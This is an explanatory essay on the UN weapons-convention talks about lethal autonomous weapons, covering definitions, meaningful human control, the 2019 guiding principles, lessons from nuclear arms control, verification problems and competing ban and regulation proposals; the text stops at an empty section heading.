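# The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons and what they show about arms control for military AI

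## How autonomous weapons came before the UN weapons convention, 2013 to 2019

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need new rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Their papers call the lethal kind lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The talks produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in November 2026 the governments agreed to work on an international instrument, though they have yet to decide whether it will be legally binding. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the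 talks as the focal point of intergovernmental discussion about artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Israeli Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, searching for the types of radar signal stored in its memory, and when it finds one it dives onto the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but no person chooses the particular radar or has to check what is beside it before the explosion.

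Whether the Harpy is autonomous or merely automatic depends on the definition. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (directive quoted in Hammerton, *LAWS Need Laws*). The Harpy seems to fit. But one can also argue that it only matches a signal against a list, much as a landmine responds to a footstep, and that autonomy should mean more than that. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition from the standpoint of the law of armed conflict, so people kept confusing legal, ethical and political arguments. Crootof proposed a definition based on whether a weapon acts on "conclusions derived from gathered information", and concluded that autonomous weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch, considering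 the same arsenals at about the same time, wrote in *Precedent for Preemption* that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet".

A wide definition of autonomous weapons covers weapons that armed forces already own and do not intend to give up, while a narrow one, limited to machines that learn and set their own goals, may cover nothing now in service. In 2018 Russia asked the other governments to concentrate on future weapons with "advanced" AI and leave out existing systems, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record. In 2019 India suggested defining these weapons by their ability to learn by themselves or redefine their mission, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. At a late-night session that August, the Russian delegation displeased the others by repeatedly denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of these weapons, on the grounds that many existing weapons have it.

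Delegations could agree that autonomy is a spectrum. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) adds that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy. For example, a drone may navigate by itself while a person chooses the target. Delegations therefore concentrated on two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. This narrowed the question but did not answer it, because a spectrum has no natural point at which to draw a line. Some governments wanted a working definition first, while others thought the talks could go on without one. The talks went on without one until delegations settled on a characterisation years later.

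### Five protocols and a habit of consensus

The CCW has a framework convention, which contains general provisions such as the rules for joining, and five protocols, which contain the restrictions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. Article 4, reprinted by DIPublico, requires a state to accept only two protocols when it joins, so the number of parties varies by protocol. In July 2023 UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the convention, 109 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 to the one on explosive remnants. By 2026 the convention had 128 parties, which it calls "High Contracting Parties".

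Any party may propose a new protocol, and a state that dislikes the result can decline to join it. Agreement is still difficult because the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so any state can block a protocol by objecting, even if that state would never have joined it.

The parties decide by consensus, but Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears in neither the convention's article on new protocols nor the rules of procedure. The article only requires states to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they had adopted without a vote in 1980. Rosert writes in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) that they did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that the 1980 adoption created no rule for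 the future, and Rosert argues that the parties could switch to a two-thirds majority whenever a majority of them wanted to.

This reading of the treaty is persuasive, but it helps the talks on autonomous weapons less than it might, because the mandate of the expert group conducting them requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Deciding by consensus also has a poor record from a campaigner's point of view. When some members opposed bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, supporters had to conclude separate treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008.

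### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons found their best precedent in the CCW's own Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it before such weapons were in wide use.

Banning blinding laser weapons took some years. Sweden proposed a ban on anti-personnel lasers in April and June 1988 and failed both times, according to an account in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. American forces took two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. US military lawyers concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was lawful, and Human Rights Watch named the United States as one of the major opponents of a ban. In September 1995, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relayed a warning from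 the Red Cross and other groups that at least eight countries were researching these weapons, though none was mass-producing them.

States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, at the first of the CCW's roughly five-yearly Review Conferences (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The same conference failed to finish its main business, which was landmines, as SIPRI noted. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998), the Red Cross called this the first time since the prohibition of exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. That claim is slightly overstated, because Ratnasabapathy had reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in 1991, and the Red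 Cross itself counted the soldier among the first known victims of such a weapon.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic offered the laser protocol as a model for autonomous weapons in 2015. Crootof replied within weeks, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), that new regulation was needed but that the model ignored crucial differences between the two cases. The talks show some of these differences. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one purpose, and armies could give it up while keeping their laser rangefinders. Many weapons have some degree of autonomy, so a ban has to specify how much is too much. Armed forces also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers. Delegations in 2019 spoke of better accuracy, less danger to their own personnel, and operations over longer periods and larger areas. The precedent does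 support the campaigners on one point, because the conference adopted the laser ban by consensus even though the United States had opposed it shortly before.

### From an informal meeting to an expert group

On 22 April 2013, a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and called for a ban on weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves (*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). Later that year, the annual meeting of CCW parties told the chair to bring experts together informally in 2014. Their mandate was only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

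The experts met in May 2014, with representatives of more than eighty states, and again in 2015 and 2016. Each meeting sent a report to the parties. After the three meetings, governments held very different views of what problem these weapons posed, and so of what to do about it. The Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016, nonetheless made the talks formal. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the parties decided to establish "an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts". "Open-ended" means that every party may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and non-governmental groups.

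The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Governments kept this wording vague on purpose because they disagreed about where the talks should lead. Still, the task went further than the informal meetings because the group had to produce recommendations and agree on them by consensus.

The Group of Governmental Experts held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017. According to Digital Watch, the delegations concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. They also agreed to look further into how people and machines interact in the use of force. These points covered most of what the delegations adopted two years later.

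### Meaningful human control

If nobody can say where on the spectrum a machine becomes autonomous, one can ask instead how much control a person has. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It means that a person must understand an attack well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. For the Harpy, this means asking whether the crew know which radars will trigger it, how long it may circle, over how large an area, and what else is in that area, and whether they can still call it off.

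By 2019 many delegations held that human control over weapons was necessary for compliance with international humanitarian law, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records no shared understanding of the concept. Several delegations said control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that many weapons in service do not allow real-time supervision, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. An artillery crew, for example, cannot recall a shell it has fired. If control requires the ability to intervene until impact, many weapons that no government regards as autonomous would fail the test.

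Australia and the United States objected to the word "control" in "meaningful human control" because governments could read it in different and even contradictory ways. Australia preferred to describe a "system of control" that runs from design through training to use. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its own directive, which requires designs that allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" seems no more exact than "meaningful". The practical difference seems to be when the person acts. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests some continuing influence over what the weapon does. Austria, Brazil and Mexico, by contrast, thought that ethics mattered as well as law and military need, and that it required a human being to take part directly in decisions to use force.

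Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom offered substitutes for "human control", including human supervision, human involvement and human authority. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report because, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the United States insisted. Brazil and Costa Rica criticized the removal. The report uses "human–machine interaction" instead.

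### The eleven guiding principles

In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) reports that the last meeting of the 2019 session ended at 03:08 and calls the outcome disappointing. That November the parties approved the principles and annexed them to their final report (United Nations, *Rapport final*, 2019, French version). The letters below match the official text.

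Principle (a) affirms that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. Richard Moyes observes in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that no government had ever disputed this. He criticises more sharply the omission of human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict, for instance by police. Governments did dispute whether existing humanitarian law is clear enough to deal with autonomous weapons, but the principle does not address that question.

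Three principles concern people. Under (b), humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (c), added in 2019, comes closest to human control. Under it, interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful, and the "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on the "operational context" and on what the weapon can do. Moyes thought this useful, but only as a placeholder, since "operational context" could mean one particular attack or only that the weapon will be used at sea. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability, including by operating weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Article 36 sees a gap here, because an officer may be formally accountable for a weapon that the state has authorised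 to act so widely that the officer cannot reasonably be responsible for what it does.

Under principle (e), a state must review any new weapon it develops or acquires to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This restates a duty from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Many governments in 2019 trusted these reviews. Austria doubted that they would be enough, because each state conducts its own at its own discretion and so they create no common standard. A panel of scientists, iPRAW, added that reviewers may struggle with components that rely on machine learning. Under principle (g), states should assess risks and take measures to reduce them during the design, testing and deployment of any weapon. Moyes conceded that this principle might be of some use, since states could use it to consider harms that the law of armed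 conflict does not count.

Under principle (f), states developing these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the weapons. The principle asks only that these issues be "considered" and does not require any particular safeguard.

Principle (i) says policymakers should not "anthropomorphize" these technologies, that is, treat them as persons. This guards against a real confusion, though it may look out of place in a diplomatic text. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine could never comply with the rule of proportionality, but that rule binds the people who plan and order an attack. Objecting that the machine cannot obey it treats the duty as if it had passed to the machine, which principle (b) rules out.

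The remaining three principles are mostly reassurances. States should consider how the new technologies might help uphold the law (h), a point the United States pressed, and they should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). Principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, and Moyes noticed that it does not say "the appropriate framework".

The eleven principles do not prohibit anything. A government could endorse all of them and go on developing any weapon that was already lawful. The principles do not define an autonomous weapon, so they leave open whether the Harpy is one, and they set no minimum of human involvement in an attack. They also have no legal force of their own. They are not a protocol, no state has ratified them, and their opening paragraph presents them as guidance for the group's further work, "without prejudice to the result of future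 discussions". Where a principle repeats an existing obligation, as (a) and (e) do, states are bound by the older law. France and Germany, working through the Alliance for Multilateralism, attached the same text to a political declaration, which gave it more standing but did not make it binding.

Some states already wanted a treaty, but the dispute in 2019 was over the group's next mandate. Most governments wanted the group to "develop" a framework of rules as well as clarify and consider one, and to hold thirty days of meetings over two years. Russia objected that the group could not enlarge its own mandate, and that twenty days were enough because the CCW was short of money. In November the parties added "development" to the mandate and set ten days of meetings for 2020. For 2021 they could agree only on a range of ten to twenty days.

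## Matthijs Maas's three lessons from nuclear weapons, 2019

In the year that CCW parties approved the eleven principles, Matthijs Maas (2019) asked in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* whether governments can control military AI. Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen, drew on the history of nuclear weapons. He considered efforts to "prevent, channel, or contain" the militarization of AI, so an agreement that only slowed a weapon's spread would count as a partial success. He drew three lessons. The first is that institutionalised norms can slow proliferation, and the second is that organised experts can bring about arms control. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents that human supervisors cannot reliably prevent, so assurances of meaningful human control are "largely inadequate".

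Sceptics can dismiss the ban on blinding lasers by saying that armies had little use for them, but nobody can say that of nuclear weapons. If states have held back even with nuclear weapons, arms races are not inevitable, and governments sometimes accept limits that conflict with their immediate interests.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These writers generally agree, as Maas does, that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because most uses of AI are not weapons. They also list large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is intangible and changes fast, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. For example, negotiators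 on AI can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in the American lead.

This defence works well for warnings and for concepts such as deterrence. It works less well for Maas's first two lessons, which are about causes. If norms or experts restrained nuclear weapons through some mechanism, the lesson applies to AI only if the same mechanism can work there.

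### Norms and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do. Governments institutionalise it by backing it with treaties, inspectors and official routines, so that states face consequences for breaking it. The main nuclear example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the treaty's first fifty years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

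Supporters of the treaty think it works in two ways. Inspections let governments see what their rivals are doing, which makes cheating riskier and gives nervous neighbours less reason to assume the worst. Membership also matters in domestic politics, because a minister who wants a bomb has to argue for breaking a treaty as well as for spending the money.

But countries choose whether to join. Those with no interest in nuclear weapons had every reason to sign and would have held back anyway, so simply comparing members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in 2016, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. Treating each country in each year as a separate case, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members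 that looked very similar on this and other measures. In a regression on the matched cases, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

The treaty may not account for all of this large difference. Matching can only use what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. Overall, the evidence suggests that the treaty reduces proliferation, but it is not conclusive. Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS counts, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

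Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from membership, which brings inspections, access to civilian nuclear technology and the threat of sanctions as well as the norm. The study does not show how much the norm would have achieved alone, and an agreement on autonomous weapons might have to rely on a norm alone. The treaty is also unequal, since it lets only five members have nuclear weapons. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. In the CCW, any state disadvantaged by such a bargain could block it.

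### Whether anyone could check

Suppose governments agreed that a person must approve every attack. Two drones could have identical hardware, but only one might run software that waits for approval. An inspector could not tell them apart from the outside, and a check of the code would be valid only until the next update. Enriching uranium, by contrast, requires industrial plant and a material that inspectors can measure. The difficulty of verification is the most serious objection to applying the first lesson to AI, and Hatz cites Maas among the writers who recognise it.

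Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like the submarine. Armies can understand a rule of "no gas," but a rule of "no AI" would resemble a late nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization." States banned exploding bullets without renouncing industry, however, and they could likewise restrict particular military uses of AI.

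Scharre and Lamberth use a long list of historical cases to derive conditions under which such restrictions last. Arms control has to be desirable, so states must judge that a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value. This explains why most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far worse but also far more useful. Arms control also has to be feasible. The rule must be clear, armies must be able to follow it in war, and states must have some way to check whether others comply. It also helps if only a few states need to agree.

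Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these conditions. Armed forces expect a lot from them, many countries can build them, and delegations have struggled even to define them. Rules also have to survive changes in the technology. Maas argued in *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change'*, a dissertation submitted in 2020, that new AI capabilities will put constant pressure on older treaties to adapt. Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing early rules on a weapon's intended purpose instead of its technical details, as the laser protocol does. That is harder with autonomy, because the same function can serve both a ship shooting down missiles and a drone hunting people.

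Arms control without inspection is common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from an Uppsala University database, dating from 1817 to 2021, by type of oversight. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body can check compliance. Others require states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight at all. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

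Wan and colleagues infer that agreements without oversight are fragile. Their count cannot establish that, because it covers what the treaties provide for, not how well states kept them. Some of the cases in Scharre and Lamberth suggest otherwise. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas have no formal verification, nor does the CCW, yet its ban on blinding lasers has worked "remarkably well". Scharre and Lamberth argue that a treaty's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that states hold back in war mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. For that to work, states must be able to see what the enemy is doing, if only through their own intelligence services.

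This only partly answers the objection. Intelligence services can photograph a missile silo, and doctors can recognise injuries from gas, but it would be hard to prove that no person approved a particular drone strike. A state could therefore suspect its rival of cheating, remove human approval from its own weapons and never learn whether it was right. Hatz describes two ways round the problem. Baker thinks verification may become manageable if inspectors track chips instead of software. This suits large data centres better than small drones, which can probably use ordinary commercial chips. Hickey, drawing on a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, proposes making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. That seems more promising for weapons, but states would have to accept it while still designing them.

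### The strategists and the missile treaty

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims and can shape what governments want. Maas cites the classic nuclear study, Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on American strategists. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so political leaders had no experience to learn from and depended on theory. Around 1960, civilian strategists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied that theory. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and that each is safer when the other does not fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack.

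This led to the odd conclusion that defences against missiles could be dangerous. A country that could shoot down most of a weakened retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to be sure of getting through. Members of this circle advised the Kennedy administration or joined it, and American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues at private conferences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. In Adler's view, the experts had changed what leaders on both sides believed to be in their interest. The treaty might have come about without the theory, because missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, but it is hard to see why governments would have thought of limiting defences if nobody had suggested it.

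Experts on AI could play the same role by explaining how these systems fail and which rules would be workable. Despite its name, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts is not such a community, because its members are delegations representing their governments' positions. Outside scientists, such as the iPRAW panel that commented on weapons reviews, come closer.

Many of the people who know most about AI, however, work for companies that sell it. The American government, by contrast, controlled nuclear technology from the start and could bring the strategists into office. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that AI is linked to economic competition and the interests of "a handful of technology companies". An engineer whose employer supplies targeting software has a personal stake in the rules for it. AI experts also disagree about the risks, but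 an epistemic community needs a shared view of the problem before it can persuade anyone else.

The strategists were not independent either, since RAND got most of its money from the Air Force. Employees can also act against their employer's interests. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. The staff had changed what one company would do, but Maas's second lesson depends on experts changing what governments want, as Adler's strategists had done with two governments.

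Cooperation between experts on opposite sides also has limits. Hatz reports a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required specialists to work together closely rather than just pass on information, and each side risked exposing secrets. A general idea, such as the danger of missile defences, is easier to share than the details of a safety mechanism. AI experts might therefore spread an understanding of why a weapon is dangerous long before they can help a rival make it safer.

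### Normal accidents and human control

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called accidents "normal" if a system's design makes them unavoidable, even when they are rare and people run the system well. They occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot see or fully understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one spreads before anybody can stop it. American nuclear forces had both properties. Satellites, airborne bombers and command posts were so closely linked that small technical faults or operator errors could grow into major false alarms.

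*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) had already applied the theory to AI. Machine-learning systems are complex in Perrow's sense because even their makers cannot fully anticipate what they will do. Many are also tightly coupled, since they act faster than a person can follow. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each is another part that can fail unnoticed, and users who trust a safeguard may take more risks. These problems are worse in war than in a hospital or a power grid, where everyone involved at least wants the system to be safe. In war, data are unreliable, the enemy tries to deceive the system, and each side is under pressure to field new weapons before testing them properly.

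Such accidents happened with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can recommend that its crew fire. In Iraq, the equipment for telling friend from foe failed to recognise allied aircraft. The system classified them as threats and prompted the crew to approve an attack. The crew could refuse, but they had little time and were used to trusting the system, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They approved the attack, and the missiles hit friendly planes, including a British Tornado whose two crew members died.

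A person approved each attack in this chain, but that did not prevent the accident. Maas concludes that regulators should not rely on a human in the loop, who may just be there to take the blame. Supporters of meaningful human control can object that the Patriot crews did not have such control, because they understood too little of what they were approving.

The objection is fair, but it makes the standard very demanding. A crew would have to know the system well enough to spot its rare errors and have enough time to act on their suspicion. Few weapons that must stop an incoming missile could meet that standard. Maas's criticism holds if a government uses "meaningful human control" to mean only that somebody presses a button. A government that adopted the stricter meaning would have to slow down or give up some weapons that it now regards as properly supervised.

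### AI already in use

A more practical objection to the third lesson is that armed forces have heard the warning and gone ahead. The Patriot stayed in service after 2003. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid deployment of weapons and command systems that use AI, with too little study of how they affect military decisions. Scharre and Lamberth, summarising work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, write that weapons armies have already built into their operations tend to be hard to regulate. Armies may come to accept the accidents.

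On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. The data still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade. People decided to strike, but they were working at great speed and deferred to the system.

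The missile was not an autonomous weapon, because it flew to a target that people had approved. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building. The Minab strike also fits Perrow's theory imperfectly. An air-defence crew has to hurry when a missile is incoming, but planners have time to recheck a school that has stood in one place for ten years. Maas had acknowledged that a human check can work fairly well when decisions are not urgent. The haste at Minab seems to have come from the pace of the campaign, which commanders could have changed.

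Even so, Minab supports the third lesson more than it undermines it. A rule that a person must approve every attack would not have saved the school, because people did approve the attack. Widespread use changes which rules are worth having, but it does not make rules impossible. Armies had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades before many states banned them. Maas suggested several measures that do not depend on an alert operator. Designers can build in delays or make a system's workings easier to inspect. Commanders can limit a system's autonomy or speed when they use it outside the conditions it was made for, and operators can share reports of accidents. A more recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, as one of several measures to prevent accidental war. Rivals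 could accept such an agreement without opening their software to inspection. Delays and limits on autonomy are harder to agree on, because a state that adopts them alone may have slower weapons than its rivals.

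## Proposals for a ban or for regulation, 2018 to 2023

A state that limits its own weapons wants assurance that its rivals will do the same. Between 2018 and 2023, governments submitted several competing sets of rules to the expert group. The proposals differed on which autonomous weapons to ban, what to require of the rest, and whether the rules should be legally binding.

### A full ban and a call to negotiate

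A full ban, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had sought since 2013, would forbid any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Armies could keep remotely piloted drones and other weapons whose targets a person chooses. The best argument for a ban is moral. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports Egypt's view that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill or harm people. This objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes, so better sensors would not remove it.

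The usual reply is that a ban this wide would cover weapons that protect people. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could pick them out, and no navy is likely to give it up. A ban would therefore need exceptions, and negotiators could not write them without the definition that delegations had failed to agree on.

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the expert group negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. They left the negotiators to decide which weapons it would forbid. There is a good case for starting negotiations before agreeing on a definition. Until a government knows what a treaty will prohibit, it cannot tell what it would give up under a wide or narrow definition, so it has little reason to compromise on one. Russia replied that negotiation was premature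 while the weapons had no common definition. Its delegation weakened that argument by spending a night in 2019 denying that autonomy was one of the weapons' key characteristics.

### The Red Cross and the two-tier approach

The International Committee of the Red Cross made a more detailed proposal in 2021. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target human beings. States could keep other autonomous weapons, but would have to limit the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers.

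The Red Cross's case for a ban on targeting people rests partly on the difficulty of detecting when a soldier may no longer be attacked. A military radar remains a lawful target whatever its operators do, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at that moment, and a sensor may not register this. One objection is that tanks have people in them too, so the line between people and objects is less clear than it looks. The United States also argues that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. That may prove true of some weapons, but to meet the Red Cross's concern, a weapon would have to recognise surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

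This structure, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Governments differ on which weapons to prohibit. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed to outlaw only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Their proposed ban is much narrower than the Red Cross's, since it could allow a weapon that seeks out and attacks people as long as a commander had set its limits.

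The approach appeals to governments because they can keep weapons already in service, and because they can agree on the structure before deciding which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Seventy states supported a joint statement along these lines at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. But agreement on the structure can hide disagreement about what belongs in each tier. If the first tier bans only weapons that no army wants, the treaty's value depends entirely on the restrictions in the second.

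### Building on existing law, or leaving it alone

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper of "principles and good practices" in 2022, and the United States and its partners followed it with draft articles in 2023. The articles would forbid autonomous weapons meant for attacking civilians, and weapons whose effects a commander cannot limit as humanitarian law requires. States could use all others if they reviewed and tested them, trained the operators and took precautions in attack. The sponsors deliberately limited the prohibitions to what existing law already forbids.

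One advantage of the draft is that it explains what existing duties mean for a new kind of weapon, in terms that the armed forces most likely to own such weapons could accept. It also allows for the gains in accuracy that American delegations expect. Those delegations wanted states to encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it, and offered air-defence systems such as Phalanx as models of how people and machines should work together.

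Bode and colleagues doubt that these are good models because, like the Patriot crews in Iraq, air-defence crews often have too little time and understanding to question the system's choice. When armies routinely use weapons in this way, weak control gradually comes to seem normal, although no government has publicly argued for it. Rules based on present practice could then make that weak standard official.

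Russia opposed even new non-binding measures. It accepted that people should control autonomous weapons but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. The best argument for this position is that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, including those not yet invented, while a treaty that lists forbidden weapons may imply that the rest are acceptable. However, the existing rules are very general: they oblige a commander to distinguish civilians from combatants but do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets by itself.

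Russia also called the whole discussion speculative because the weapons did not yet exist, while citing experience with existing systems as proof of the benefits of autonomy. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya. The manufacturer says the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, so this may not have been an autonomous attack, but the technology governments were discussing was clearly no longer distant.

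Critics add that Russia's conduct in Ukraine discredits its assurances about precision and respect for the law. In July 2022 Russia said it had carried out a "high-precision" missile strike on a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia. The strike killed more than 20 civilians. Such conduct is a good reason to distrust the assurances but a weaker argument for a treaty, since a government that breaks existing law may also break a new one.

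### The Harpy under three proposals

The radar-hunting Harpy shows how far apart these proposals are. A full ban would probably make it illegal, because no person chooses which radar it attacks. A supporter of the Harpy could answer that the crew exercise control when they choose the area and the type of signal. Whether the ban covered the Harpy would then depend on how the ban defined control.

The Red Cross's rules would probably allow the Harpy, because it attacks equipment and its makers can say in advance which signals will trigger it. But the crew could not let it roam widely for hours, because the longer it flies and the more ground it covers, the less they know about what is beside the radar it finds. The choice of signals also matters because, as Bode and colleagues note, designers often make a target profile broad so that the weapon misses fewer real targets, and a broad profile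 also includes things that nobody meant to attack.

The American-led articles would also allow the Harpy. A commander might well set the same limits on time and area, but would be making a judgement about one attack rather than following a treaty rule. If an engineer replaced the radar receiver with a camera that recognises armed soldiers, the Red Cross proposal would forbid the new weapon outright, but the articles would let a state use it if the state could show that the weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians well enough.

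### China's narrow definition

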